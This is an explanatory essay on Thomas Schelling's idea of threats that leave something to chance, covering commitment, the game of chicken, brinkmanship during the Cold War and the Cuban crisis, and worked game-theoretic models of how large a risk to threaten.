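# Threats that leave something to chance: credible deterrence through shared risk

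## Why is a threat hard to believe when carrying it out would ruin the threatener?

A threat that leaves something to chance is one whose fulfilment lies partly outside the threatener's control. If the other side defies it, disaster may follow whether or not the threatener then wants it. The economist Thomas Schelling named the idea in 1960, when nuclear strategists were struggling with threats that would ruin both sides if carried out. An opponent who understands this has good reason to doubt such a threat, and a threat has no deterrent effect if nobody believes it.

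### Threats, warnings and commitments

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used "threat" more narrowly than everyday speech does, where it means any announcement of harm to come. He meant a declaration that the speaker will respond to another's act in a way he would plainly prefer not to once the act has happened. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat. If he says he will call the police, he is only giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. Someone giving a warning only has to make it heard, but someone making a threat must also overcome the hearer's suspicion that he will not want to carry it out.

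A threat's credibility is how strongly the target believes that defying it will bring the threatened harm. A commitment is a step that removes or penalises one's own later option to back down. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) gives an example of each: a general who burns the bridges behind his troops can no longer retreat, while a politician who makes a public promise can still break it but would be embarrassed.

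Deterrence means using a threat to keep someone from starting an action. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, means using a threat to make someone act or stop an action already under way. Schelling illustrated the difference with two cars in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A driver who parks across another's path has nothing more to do, because the other driver must now decide whether to collide. Making the parked car move is harder, because the moving driver has to go so fast that he can no longer stop in time and only the parked driver can prevent the crash. Compellence also needs a deadline, whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. Both need an assurance as well as a threat, since "One more step and I shoot" works only on someone who believes he will be safe if he stops.

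### The threat game, solved backwards

Suppose one country, the threatener, protects a small ally, and another, the target, wants to seize some of the ally's land. The threatener announces that it will respond to any seizure with all-out nuclear war. The target moves first, and then the threatener responds. The numbers below represent how much each side likes or dislikes each outcome.

```
Target chooses
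|
+-- Complies ....................... Target    0   Threatener    0
|
+-- Defies; threatener chooses
    |
    +-- Does nothing ............... Target   +1   Threatener   -1
    |
    +-- Carries out the threat ..... Target -100   Threatener -100
```

Game theorists solve such a tree by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then treating its result as known. Here the threatener decides last. The target has already taken the land, so the threatener can either accept a loss of 1 or carry out the threat and lose 100, and it does nothing. The target can work this out in advance, so it compares 0 for complying with +1 for defying, and it defies, just as it would have done without the announcement.

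Such a threat can be hard to believe even when the threatener means it. Schelling noted that governments have made threats sincerely and changed their minds when the moment came. The target cares only about what the threatener will want at that moment, when the seizure the threat was meant to prevent has already happened and punishment cannot undo it.

A bigger punishment does not make the threat more believable. If each side would lose 1,000 in a war instead of 100, the threatener has even more reason to do nothing. Schelling observed in a footnote that a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe, because a threat that succeeds is never carried out.

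A threat can fail even if carrying it out would hurt the target far more than the threatener. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's well-known 1950s textbook had characterised threats roughly as working when they would hurt the target more, which Schelling thought was mistaken. Suppose that, in the tree, punishment would make the target lose 1,000 and the threatener only 2. The threatener would still rather do nothing and lose 1, so the threat fails. Now suppose that punishment would make the threatener lose 100 and the target only 5, but the threatener has somehow made it impossible for itself to do nothing. The target must then choose between 0 and −5, so it complies, even though the threatener would have lost twenty times as much.

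That second case shows why a threatener would want to commit itself. By cutting off its own tempting option, it ends up with 0 instead of −1. It still doesn't want to carry out the threat, but it does want to have bound itself beforehand. Binding oneself convincingly is difficult because both sides would like to find a way round a threat once it has failed, so any loophole that the target can see in advance weakens the threat from the start. Schelling read the Berlin Wall this way. Western troops occupied West Berlin, and the Soviet Union did not dare to enter it, but the Western commitment to the city as a whole was vague. When the Wall went up in 1961, that vagueness let Western governments decide that they were not obliged to knock it down. Schelling suspected that a firmer obligation might have prevented the Wall, although nobody can test that.

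Game theorists took a few years to formalize this argument. Their basic notion of a stable outcome, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. In the tree above, "comply" paired with "punish if defied" is a Nash equilibrium because the target would lose by defying, and the threatener loses nothing by planning a punishment it never has to carry out. In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, under which each strategy must also be the best available at every later point that the game could reach. "Punish if defied" fails this test because, once defied, the threatener would do better not to punish. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Schelling's work on commitment with inspiring Selten's test, which remains the standard way to rule out empty threats.

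### From massive retaliation to mutual assured destruction

The problem became important in American strategy in the 1950s, partly because of money. In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, a speech he gave as President Eisenhower's secretary of state, Dulles (1954) put the yearly cost of American security at more than $50 billion and the projected budget deficit for 1954 at $11 billion. He argued that no local defence could by itself contain the land armies of the Communist states. The United States would therefore reinforce local defences with "massive retaliatory power" and respond to aggression at places and by means of its own choosing. He compared this to a town that relies on its police instead of posting an armed guard in every house. The policy became known as massive retaliation. Schelling used it as a leading example of a threat that the threatener would have no incentive to carry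 out, at least in response to a small encroachment.

The threat was easier to believe while the United States had little to fear from a nuclear war, when the threatener's loss in the last branch of the tree was nowhere near 100. Growing Soviet forces raised that loss. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, recalls that strategists of the 1950s and early 1960s saw a new condition coming, in which each superpower could absorb a massive nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Strategists call weapons that can do this secure second-strike forces, and they call the condition mutual assured destruction, or MAD. It depends on how many weapons would survive a surprise attack, not on how many a country owns. Both sides therefore dispersed their missiles and bombers, hardened their silos and put warheads on submarines, as Slantchev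 (2014) explains in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes.

Secure forces made a surprise attack in a crisis less tempting, because no first strike could disarm the other side. They also meant that neither side could start a nuclear war and survive it. Powell points out that if each country can make the other lose more than it could gain from any conflict, it is not obvious why either should be able to coerce the other, since the two arsenals might cancel each other out.

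The doubt was strongest where one country promised to fight for another. Schelling remarked that nobody seemed to question whether American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen question whether American missiles would strike Russia if it attacked France. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) records President Charles de Gaulle telling President John F. Kennedy in Paris that, since the Soviet Union and the United States could now destroy each other, the United States would find it extremely difficult to decide to use nuclear weapons. De Gaulle expected it to use them only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. He added that in Kennedy's place he would not know when he would use them either.

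De Gaulle had a motive for pressing the point, because he wanted France to have its own bomb and its own national defence. But State Department notes written before Dulles was due to visit him in July 1958 show that American officials also expected the European allies to soon stop trusting the United States to risk its own devastation for them. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, de Gaulle's foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, thought nuclear retaliation to save Europe had been a sensible strategy while the United States was clearly ahead, but had become entirely unrealistic. These records are good evidence of what allies and American officials feared, but much weaker evidence of what Moscow believed. De Gaulle said only that he was not certain the Soviet leaders believed the American promise.

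Kennedy replied that the United States kept troops in Europe so that any attack there would be, physically and automatically, an attack on the United States. Exposing them to attack committed the United States to respond. The Western garrison in Berlin, about 12,000 soldiers of whom 7,000 were American, could not have stopped the Soviet army. But as Schelling bluntly put it, the soldiers could die, and in a way that would make it very hard for Washington to let the matter rest. Kennedy asked in return how France, once it had nuclear weapons, would persuade the Germans that it would use them on Germany's behalf. De Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic. This was a fair reply, but in making it he conceded that a French guarantee would face the same difficulty.

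### The game of chicken

The threat game gives one side the threat and the other side the first move. In a confrontation between two nuclear powers both can threaten, and neither has to go first. The simplest picture of that situation is the game of chicken, which takes its name from a contest between two drivers who speed towards each other. Whoever swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both may die. With the same numbers as before, and driver A's result listed first in each cell:

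| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

A does best to swerve if it expects B to go straight, and to go straight if it expects B to swerve. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which exactly one driver gives way, and each driver wants it to be the other. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. With these numbers, each goes straight one time in a hundred, and they crash once in ten thousand meetings. Crashes happen more often in this equilibrium when they are milder. Slantchev works through a version in which each driver loses only 5 in a crash; each then goes straight one time in five, and they crash in 4 per cent of cases.

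The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes the same point with two countries that dispute a territory and must decide whether to mobilise their armies. For plausible values, war becomes less likely as the loser's outcome improves, so softening defeat may help prevent war, as may limiting the winner's prize. If a country would rather fight than suffer the humiliation of giving way, the game is no longer chicken. The threat to fight is then credible, but both sides still mobilise.

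In chicken, a driver can gain a large advantage by committing himself first. In Slantchev's version, a driver who visibly destroys his ability to back down before the other has moved can expect to gain 1. If he leaves the option open and both sides choose at random, he can expect to lose 0.2. The legal doctrine of the "last clear chance" assigns blame for an accident to whoever could still have prevented it, and Schelling saw that in this kind of contest the advantage often goes to the side that leaves that chance to its opponent. But both drivers can reason this way, and if each throws away the steering wheel before noticing that the other has done the same, they crash, although neither wanted to.

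### The answers that strategists gave

In the bare threat game, a response is a deliberate choice, the two sides meet only once, punishment is all or nothing, and the target knows how the threatener ranks the outcomes. Each of the main answers to the credibility problem drops one of these assumptions. Automatic retaliation removes the option of doing nothing by leaving the response to a machine or to standing orders that nobody can countermand. Reputation makes doing nothing worse for the threatener, because a state that backs down in one place must expect others to disbelieve its threats elsewhere. Limited strikes reduce the punishment to something the threatener could bear to carry out, with the prospect of more to follow. Seeming irrational, which later writers called the madman strategy, aims to change what the target believes about the threatener's preferences. Shared risk, Schelling's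 own answer, replaces the decision to destroy both sides with a confrontation that might end in their destruction without anyone deciding on it. The last two are the subject here.

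## How can leaving the outcome to chance make a threat believable?

A threatener who relies on shared risk only has to be willing to accept a small chance of disaster, not to choose disaster outright. Suppose that the disputed land is now worth 5 to the threatener and that each side would still lose 100 in a war. Nobody would deliberately lose 100 to save 5. But a 2 per cent chance of losing 100 is an average loss of 2, and a threatener might well accept that to save 5. If the land is worth only 1 to the target, the same 2 per cent chance is enough to deter it.

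This sum assumes that a small chance of catastrophe is equal to a certain loss one-fiftieth the size, though Schelling, who made a similar comparison, warned that "equivalent" should be interpreted very flexibly. It also assumes that running the risk saves the land. If the target might go ahead anyway, the risk is worth running only if it raises the threatener's chance of keeping the land by more than 40 percentage points, because 40 per cent of 5 is 2.

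### Where the chance comes from

A threatener ordinarily weakens his threat by saying that he "may" act. In the eighth chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, which gave the idea its name, Schelling pointed out that he is admitting he has kept the decision for himself. The target can guess that he will prefer to spare himself by not acting, and if he then does nothing, he confirms the guess. "May" works only when the threatener could truthfully add that he isn't sure what will happen, because something outside his control will help decide it.

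The element of chance could be engineered randomness, a chance device deliberately built into the threat with odds set in advance. In the preceding chapter, Schelling had analysed fractional threats, in which the threatener commits himself to punish with a stated probability below one, for instance by tossing a coin. But a coin alone doesn't make the threat credible, because if it comes up for war, the threatener is back in the last branch of the threat game, where he would rather do nothing. The device has to bring about the disaster as well as decide whether it happens.

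Most of chapter 8 concerns a risk that nobody has to create deliberately. War might start through a false alarm, a mechanical failure, an officer's panic or mischief, or one side's misreading of the other's intentions. Schelling thought such inadvertent war more likely in a crisis, when forces go on alert and each side fears that the other may strike first. Suppose Soviet leaders notice that pressuring an American ally always puts both countries' forces on alert, and believe that alerts make accidents more dangerous. They then face a threat even if they are sure that no American president would choose war over the matter. Washington need not intend this threat or even be aware of it, since it would go on alert anyway as a precaution. Schelling suggested that this might help explain why the Soviet Union had caused less trouble than doubters of massive retaliation would have expected, but he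 offered no evidence from Moscow.

Governments add to the uncertainty. Schelling argued that even a calm and orderly government cannot know exactly how it would respond to a crisis. Its decision may depend on who is in the room, whether a particular study is finished and how forceful one adviser is. An officer with delegated authority may decide differently from the president. Officials may have left constitutional questions open because they could not settle them in advance, and secrecy limits how much they can rehearse. A government may therefore get into a situation that it is likely to escape and then fail to escape it.

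Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that accidents lead to war only by triggering decisions. Haste makes an accident so dangerous. If striking an hour earlier brings a large advantage, a government that sees something ambiguous on its radar is under great pressure to act before it has better evidence, and it knows that its enemy is under the same pressure. If its missiles would survive an attack, it can wait, and the enemy, knowing this, can also be calmer.

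The article fits awkwardly with the chapter because the secure second-strike forces Schelling wanted make inadvertent war less likely, leaving less risk for anyone to exploit. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), describe how Robert Powell extended this argument. He argued that once both arsenals are invulnerable, someone would still have to commit the irrational act of starting a nuclear war, and if that act is implausible, nothing is left to chance.

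Pauly and McDermott agree that leaders still make the choice, unless a machine retaliates by itself, but they argue that the choice is itself uncertain. A leader may overreact to an accident, lose his self-control after a humiliation, or misread the motives behind an event he did not order and could not prevent. Because neither side can be sure how the other's leader will react, chance and choice can exist together. Their argument is reasonable, but it makes the risk depend on the temperament of a few people under stress, which is harder to estimate than the failure rate of a radar.

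### Limited war and the tripwire

According to Schelling, a limited war threatens the enemy with casualties, expense and perhaps the loss of territory, and it also raises the risk of all-out war for both sides. That risk can deter him even when the direct losses would not. A Western force with no hope of beating the Soviet army might still have kept it out of Western Europe, because nobody could be sure that the fighting would stay limited.

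As Kennedy described them to de Gaulle, the American troops in Europe were a tripwire that would either set off a war or, if it failed, do nothing. Schelling proposed instead a series of wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of all-out war rises as the invader crosses one after another. For this threat to be believable, the invader only has to doubt that the two governments could stop the fighting from growing, even if he isn't certain that the United States would go to war over the first village.

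Threatening a risk of war is also safer than threatening certain war if the target fails to comply unintentionally. The target may have misunderstood the threat, or may be unable to restrain an ally acting on its behalf. A threatener who has promised certain war must then fight or lose credibility. If he has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war, he can carry out the threat in full and still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding war. Schelling admitted that reducing the risk to oneself also reduces it for the enemy, so a threat that is too safe may not deter.

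Schelling thought that a side in danger of losing a limited war might do better to keep the risk of all-out war moderate but above zero than to make the limited war as safe as possible. It cannot raise the risk just by saying so. In his example, a government that announced it was about 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday but is 7 per cent ready today would impress nobody. The side has to do something that leaves everyone a little less sure that the war can be controlled, such as introducing a new weapon, widening the area of fighting or taking on a headstrong ally. Schelling believed that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded precisely because it was risky, but it may have succeeded for other reasons.

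Shared risk can also discourage the side that is supposed to exploit it. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, built a mathematical model in which a defender chooses how heavily to arm, a challenger decides whether to challenge, and the defender then decides whether to fight. A war between them ends either conventionally or in an unintended nuclear exchange, whichever comes first. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. Let p be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, n the rate at which the war might turn nuclear, and α a constant that sets how quickly conventional wars end. Then

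```
chance of a nuclear exchange = n / ( n + α / (p(1 − p)) )
```

With n = 0.1 and α = 0.25, an even fight (p = 0.5) turns nuclear about 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 3.5 per cent for a lopsided one (p = 0.9).

A higher nuclear risk helps deter the challenger by making war worse for him, but it also makes war worse for the defender. In the example at the start of this section, a defender who would run a 2 per cent risk to save land worth 5 would not run a 6 per cent risk, and a challenger who knows this can take the land. Schram finds that the defender may then need larger conventional forces to be willing to fight than it would in a world without nuclear weapons. Leaving the outcome to chance therefore reduces the credibility problem but does not remove it. In the model, states also have a reason to finish a conflict quickly and with overwhelming force, which Schram suggests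 may help explain how the Soviet Union put down the Hungarian revolution in 1956.

An August 2026 essay in War Room, a US Army War College publication, recommends the strategy for deterring a Chinese attack on Taiwan, while acknowledging that it could be unstable. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes Russia as having "weakly approximated" the strategy.

### The slope, the boat and the black box

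The word "brinkmanship" seems to date from 1956, when the Democratic presidential candidate Adlai Stevenson used it to attack Dulles for boasting that he could take the country to the edge of nuclear war (Barash, 2020). In *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, Barash suggests that the word may have inspired Schelling's best-known illustration, in which two climbers are roped together near a drop. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But either can move closer to the edge and leap about, so that a gust of wind or a loss of balance might kill them both.

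Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper, irregularly, towards the chasm, rather than a sharp cliff edge where a person can stand firmly, look down and decide whether to jump. Neither the climber nor anyone watching can tell quite how much danger the next few steps will add. Someone who goes down the slope may slip despite his best efforts to save himself, and drag the other climber with him. Schelling therefore defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control.

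Compellence has to begin before the target complies. A deterrer can wait, like the driver who has parked across the road, but someone who wants the other person in a boat to start rowing loses by default if nothing happens. He therefore has to start the punishment and keep it going until the other person rows. The threat "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" is hard to believe, and carrying it out would be pointless because both would drown. Rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more convincing, since it creates only a small risk of disaster.

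Schelling likened a 1 per cent weekly risk of enormous disaster to steady weekly damage one-hundredth as large. The risk accumulates to nearly 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year, so the demand has to be something the target can do fairly soon.

As the ideal case, he imagined a little black box containing a roulette wheel and a device that would unquestionably provoke total war. The box's owner shows the Soviet leaders that the wheel will spin once a day, with a known probability of setting off the war. He also demonstrates that it will keep spinning until they meet his demands and that he can't stop it. If the wrong number comes up, the box will start the war automatically, so the owner doesn't promise to start one himself.

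If the threat is a box that could start a war at random on any day, the target must know the odds so that it can weigh them against what it would lose by giving way. The owner must be unable to switch the box off, and the target must have good reason to believe this. Compliance must stop the box, because a target that faces the same risk whatever it does gains nothing by giving way. The daily odds must also be low, because the box, unlike a deterrent threat, endangers both sides immediately. If it had an even chance of going off each day, half of all such threats would end in war on the first day, perhaps before the Soviet leaders had time to act.

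In a messier version from Schelling, a European country with a few nuclear missiles orders the Soviet Union out of Hungary. The Soviet leaders ignore the order because the European country's threat would be suicidal to carry out. The European country then sends one missile a day over Soviet territory, each with a random device that will explode the warhead en route unless someone shoots it down first. The explosions do damage, but the main pressure comes from the daily possibility that the two countries will stumble into an all-out war that neither wants. Nobody could give odds for the Soviet response, which, unlike the explosions, isn't randomized by design.

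Schelling used such devices as analogies for less obvious kinds of pressure, such as sending an armoured column to Berlin if the Soviet Union closed the roads. The analogy is imperfect. The box has exact odds, but its owner has a strong incentive to install a hidden off switch, so the target has good reason to distrust it. Loss of control in a crisis is easier to believe in because nobody had to build it. But the two sides may estimate the danger very differently, and a concession may not end it at once.

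### Keeping the enemy guessing

Schelling thought it was a mistake to rely on keeping the enemy guessing about a decision that the United States would still be free to make. Some people had argued that such uncertainty was enough, so the United States need not threaten certain retaliation. But the target of a threat can predict, as in the threat game, that the threatener will prefer to do nothing, especially if the target takes what it wants in moderate steps.

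The situation changes if a government puts so many troops in or near a neutral country that it does not know whether it could stay out of a fight there. Its opponent then has to guess how events will turn out, and cannot predict this from what the government would prefer. The leaders whom Pauly and McDermott describe fall somewhere between these cases. They do choose, but anger or fear may lead them to a choice that others could not predict from their interests. Building a reputation for such behaviour is a different strategy, with its own problems.

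### Surviving a crisis does not show that it was safe

A threat that creates a real risk can remain believable even after the target defies it and escapes harm. A target that defies a bluff learns that the threatener was bluffing, but it learns much less from surviving a real risk. Schelling compared this to Russian roulette, where a player who survives one round would be foolish to decide that the game is harmless.

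The comparison is exact for the black box because everybody knows its odds. In a real crisis the odds are uncertain, and avoiding war is some evidence that the risk is low. One crisis that ends without war hardly weakens the threat, but a long run of them would. Suppose the target thinks it equally likely that a certain kind of crisis carries a 2 per cent or a 20 per cent risk of war. After one crisis without war, it should lower the probability that the risk is 20 per cent from 50 to 45 per cent. After ten, it should lower that probability to about 12 per cent.

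If each crisis carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster, a state that uses the strategy repeatedly has a more than 50 per cent chance of at least one disaster by its thirty-fifth crisis. Barash objects to brinkmanship because it really does leave something important to chance. He adds that efforts to gain credibility may succeed and still make everyone less secure. Every version of the strategy is at least partly open to this objection, because a target would ignore a risk it knew to be harmless.

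### Would the threatener switch the risk off?

Suppose the target defies the threat. The threatener is worse off with every further day of risk, so if he doesn't expect the target to give way, he will want to stop. The target can foresee this and wait. The smaller threat then seems to fail for the same reason as the threat of certain war.

Schelling answered that the threatener should preferably create the risk by steps he cannot reverse, so that only the target's withdrawal can end it. This is why the box has no off switch. The threatener is still committing himself, as he would be with a machine that made war certain, but a government that would never bind itself to certain war might bind itself to a 1 per cent risk of war each week. The target would have no reason to believe in that risk until the government had taken this step.

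A crisis can itself be hard to reverse. In his article on accidental war, Schelling described two countries that have gone on extraordinary alert after a false alarm. Both would like to stand down, since the alert makes further accidents and misunderstandings more likely. But whichever relaxed first would give the other a good opportunity to attack, so they would have to relax together. Schelling urged governments to work out a schedule for this in advance. He saw the situation as a danger to avoid, but it could be useful to someone practising brinkmanship, because they could not end the risk alone.

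Schelling conceded in a footnote that a threatener who can reverse his step does not necessarily win. The target may stay firm, hoping the threatener will back down, starting a war of nerves. Schelling considered even this an improvement for the threatener, because previously the target won if neither side acted, whereas now both are in danger until one gives way. He added that a more automatic mechanism may be less risky, because the target has less incentive to prolong the danger to test the threatener's intentions.

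Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, showed that the threatener may not need an irreversible step at all. In their model, a blackmailer can take an action that causes a war with a small probability p, and he can repeat it without limit. War would hurt both sides. The victim pays him a steady amount b to leave it in peace. If it stops paying, he takes the risky action, and repeats it at frequent intervals until the payments resume. He does not let the matter drop because the victim would then conclude that he will never punish it, and would never pay again. He therefore compares the gamble with getting nothing from then on, and he gambles if

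```
(1 − p) × b  >  p × L
```

where L is his loss from war, measured over the same period as b. With p = 2 per cent, b = 5 and L = 100, the left side is 4.9 and the right side is 2, so he gambles, although he has not bound himself to anything. If the action made war certain, the left side would be zero and he would do nothing.

One historical example is the Chevalier d'Éon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. He demanded money and permission to stay in England. The French court at first found the demand ridiculous, since publishing the letters could have made him the most despised traitor in both countries. D'Éon then published a pamphlet with small extracts and vague hints, any of which might have helped the English discover the rest. France let him stay and paid him an allowance.

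Schwarz and Sonin's proof shows that such a threat can be credible, but not that it will be. A victim that believes the blackmailer will never act has no reason to pay him. The game also has other equilibria, including one in which he runs the risk every five years as a matter of routine, because he would lose his credibility if he stopped. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects of the other, which the model does not determine. The blackmailer must also be able to repeat the risk indefinitely. If he had only a fixed number of attempts, he would gain nothing by using the last one, the victim would know it, and the same reasoning would then apply to every earlier attempt. A government with only one dangerous step available cannot rely on this argument, and would still have to make that step impossible to undo.

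## How large should the risk be, and what does it cost when the threat fails?

A threat that succeeds normally does the threatener no harm, however large it is, whereas someone whose promise succeeds must keep all of it, even if a smaller promise would have been enough. In the seventh chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked why anyone would want to make a threat smaller. His main answer was that threats sometimes fail, and a smaller threat then does less harm to the person who made it.

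### The smallest threat that works

The model has only three outcomes. Payoffs are scaled so that the target gains 1 if it defies the threat and escapes, and the threatener gains 1 if the target complies.

| | Target's result | Threatener's result |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 0 | 1 |
| Target defies and escapes punishment | 1 | 0 |
| Target defies and the threatener punishes it | −X | −Y |

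Let π be the probability that the threatener punishes defiance, and P the probability that the threat fails regardless of its size. The threat may fail because the target misunderstands it, because the threatener has misjudged what the target wants, or because the target has already committed itself to defiance. The model assumes that the threatener will stick to the odds he announces, which a coin toss alone cannot guarantee.

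A target that has understood the threat and is free to choose gets 0 if it complies. If it defies, it gains 1 with probability 1 − π and loses X with probability π. It therefore complies if

```
(1 − π) − πX < 0,    which means    π > 1 / (1 + X)
```

The threatener gets 1 if the threat works, which has probability 1 − P. If the threat fails, he loses Y with probability π and otherwise gets nothing. On average, the threat is worth this much to him:

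```
1 − P − PπY
```

If he makes no threat, the target defies him and he gets 0. The threat is therefore worth making only if its average value is above 0:

```
π < (1 − P) / (PY)
```

Raising π between these limits doesn't make any more targets comply, but it increases the expected harm if the threat fails. The threatener should therefore set π just above the lower limit.

Suppose punishment would leave the target with a loss of 9 (X = 9) and the threatener with a loss of 99 (Y = 99), and one threat in twenty fails (P = 0.05). Then π must lie between 0.10 and about 0.19.

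| Chance of punishment (π) | What a target that understands the threat does | Average value to the threatener |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Defies | −4.95 |
| 0.09 | Defies | −8.91 |
| Just above 0.10 | Complies | 0.46 |
| 0.15 | Complies | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | Complies | −0.04 |
| 1 | Complies | −4.00 |

Threatening certain punishment works just as often as threatening a 10 per cent chance of it, but the threatener loses 99 each time it fails and would do better to make no threat. A threat just below the lower limit is even worse, because every target defies it and the threatener runs a 9 per cent risk of losing 99 for no benefit.

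Which threats are worth making depends on how often threats fail. With these payoffs, a threat of certain punishment is better than no threat only if fewer than 1 per cent of threats fail. If between 1 and about 9 per cent fail, only a fractional threat is worthwhile. Above that, the upper limit on the risk falls below the lower limit, so no threat is worth making.

The lottery matters here only because the available punishment is too big. Schelling pointed out that if the punishment were a fine, or a number of days in prison, the threatener could get the same result by threatening a tenth of it for certain. Someone who has only a grenade when tear gas would have been enough can't explode a tenth of it, but he can threaten a one-in-ten chance of exploding it.

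### Accidents after the target complies

A threat can also hurt the threatener when it works. A gun pointed at a burglar may go off before he has had time to surrender, and a guard dog may bite people who are only walking past. Schelling assumed that the risk of such an accident is proportional to π, as it would be if a dog that is more likely to bite trespassers is also more likely to bite passers-by. Call the risk απ. If failure is left aside for the moment, the threat is worth making if

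```
(1 − απ) − απY > 0,    which means    π < 1 / ( α(1 + Y) )
```

With Y = 99 and α = 0.05, π must be below 0.20, and a threat at π = 0.10 is worth 0.50.

Schelling treated failure and accident separately. If both can happen, with P and α each at 0.05, the threat at π = 0.10 is worth about −0.02. Each danger adds about half a percentage point to the risk of disaster, and a threatener with 1 to gain and 99 to lose can accept a total risk of only about 1 per cent. A threat that would clearly be worth making with either danger alone may therefore not be worth making with both.

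Accidents also weaken the threat itself, because a target that may suffer anyway has less reason to comply. Schelling did not adjust the lower limit for this. If the target would also lose X in an accident, the limit rises to 1 / (1 + X − αX), which is only about 0.105 in the example. But if α is 1, compliance brings no extra safety, and no probability of punishment will make the target comply.

Some threats, like rocking the boat, are dangerous before the target has had time to comply. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe him until the car is going dangerously fast. The driver must then be able to bear the risk while the hitchhiker complies and the car slows down. If the car were perfectly safe below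 sixty and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the threat wouldn't work, because no speed would be both frightening and tolerable.

In *We haven't got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) apply the same reasoning to nuclear brinkmanship. The threatener has to care how much the threatened action would harm him, because the target may defy the threat, and the disaster may happen by mistake even if the target complies. The risk has to be high enough to make the target comply and low enough for the threatener to tolerate. They consider keeping it between those limits the main practical difficulty.

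### When the numbers are wrong

The advice to choose the smallest effective π depends on P staying the same as π changes. Schelling called this a somewhat special assumption and illustrated it with burglars. Suppose some burglars steal for money and others steal for fun. A sufficient risk of prison deters the first kind, and no available risk deters the second, so raising the risk beyond what deters the first kind achieves nothing. If burglars instead differ by degrees in how much they fear prison, each increase in the risk deters a few more.

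A larger threat may then be better. In the example, raising π from 0.10 to 0.15 is worthwhile if it cuts the failure rate from 5 per cent to less than about 3.4 per cent. If the rate falls to 3 per cent, the threat's value rises from 0.46 to 0.52. But the threatener would have to know how targets differ, and he may have no record of similar threats to learn this from.

Misjudging what the target wants can lead to much larger losses. Suppose defiance is worth 2 to the target instead of 1. The lower limit on π is then about 0.18, so a target facing π = 0.10 will defy. The threatener expects to gain 0.46 but faces an average loss of 9.9. He could set π at 0.19, which would deter the target in either case, but if defiance is worth only 1 after all, the threat is then worth just 0.01 to him instead of 0.46.

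In a crisis, the threatener may not know π either. Daniel Ellsberg served in a working group during the Cuban missile crisis. As Dixit and colleagues recount, he and his immediate superiors put the probability of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. President Kennedy put it at 20 per cent on the day the American blockade began, and others report that he later put it between one in three and one in two. Ellsberg, who had not known how far the leaders were losing control, eventually decided that the higher estimates had been right.

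The highest of these estimates is 500 times the lowest. In the worked example, the highest risk at which a threat is worth making is less than twice the lowest. The comparison is loose, because the example's payoffs are invented and the estimates cover the whole crisis. Still, people who disagree this much about a risk cannot be adjusting it precisely. Dixit and colleagues therefore built a model in which the daily probability of disaster rises on its own, and the two sides can choose only whether to stay in the contest.

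Engineered randomness would remove this particular error, because the threatener would set π himself. He could still be wrong about X, Y and P.

### What the lottery does not save

At the lowest effective π, the target's average punishment still equals its average gain from defying. In the example, it has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1, which is worth 0.9 on average, and a 10 per cent chance of losing 9, which also comes to 0.9. Making the punishment worse lets the threatener use a smaller probability, but the average loss that defiance must carry stays the same:

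| Target's result if it suffers the punishment | Loss compared with escaping | Lowest effective π | Average loss from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −9 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| −999 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

The punishment in the first row only takes away what the target gained. If a threatener can impose it for certain, using a lottery instead does not reduce the expected harm to a target that defies the threat. It replaces a certain, moderate harm with a small chance of an enormous one.

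The threatener also doesn't gain by threatening a worse punishment with a lower probability. Suppose the punishment becomes a hundred times worse for both sides, so that X = 900 and Y = 9,900. The lowest effective π falls to about one in 900, but the threat is worth 0.40 to him, slightly less than before. A fractional threat has an advantage over threatening the same punishment for certain, but someone who has a smaller punishment available usually doesn't need one.

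These sums also depend on the target caring only about averages. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment*, tested this indirectly with an online game. The 267 players earned points by clicking on two planets, but clicking on one could also attract pirates. For one group, a click on that planet attracted pirates 40 per cent of the time, and each attack took 10 per cent of the player's points. For the other group, pirates came 10 per cent of the time and took 40 per cent of the points. Both groups faced the same average penalty, but players avoided the dangerous planet more when attacks were frequent and mild.

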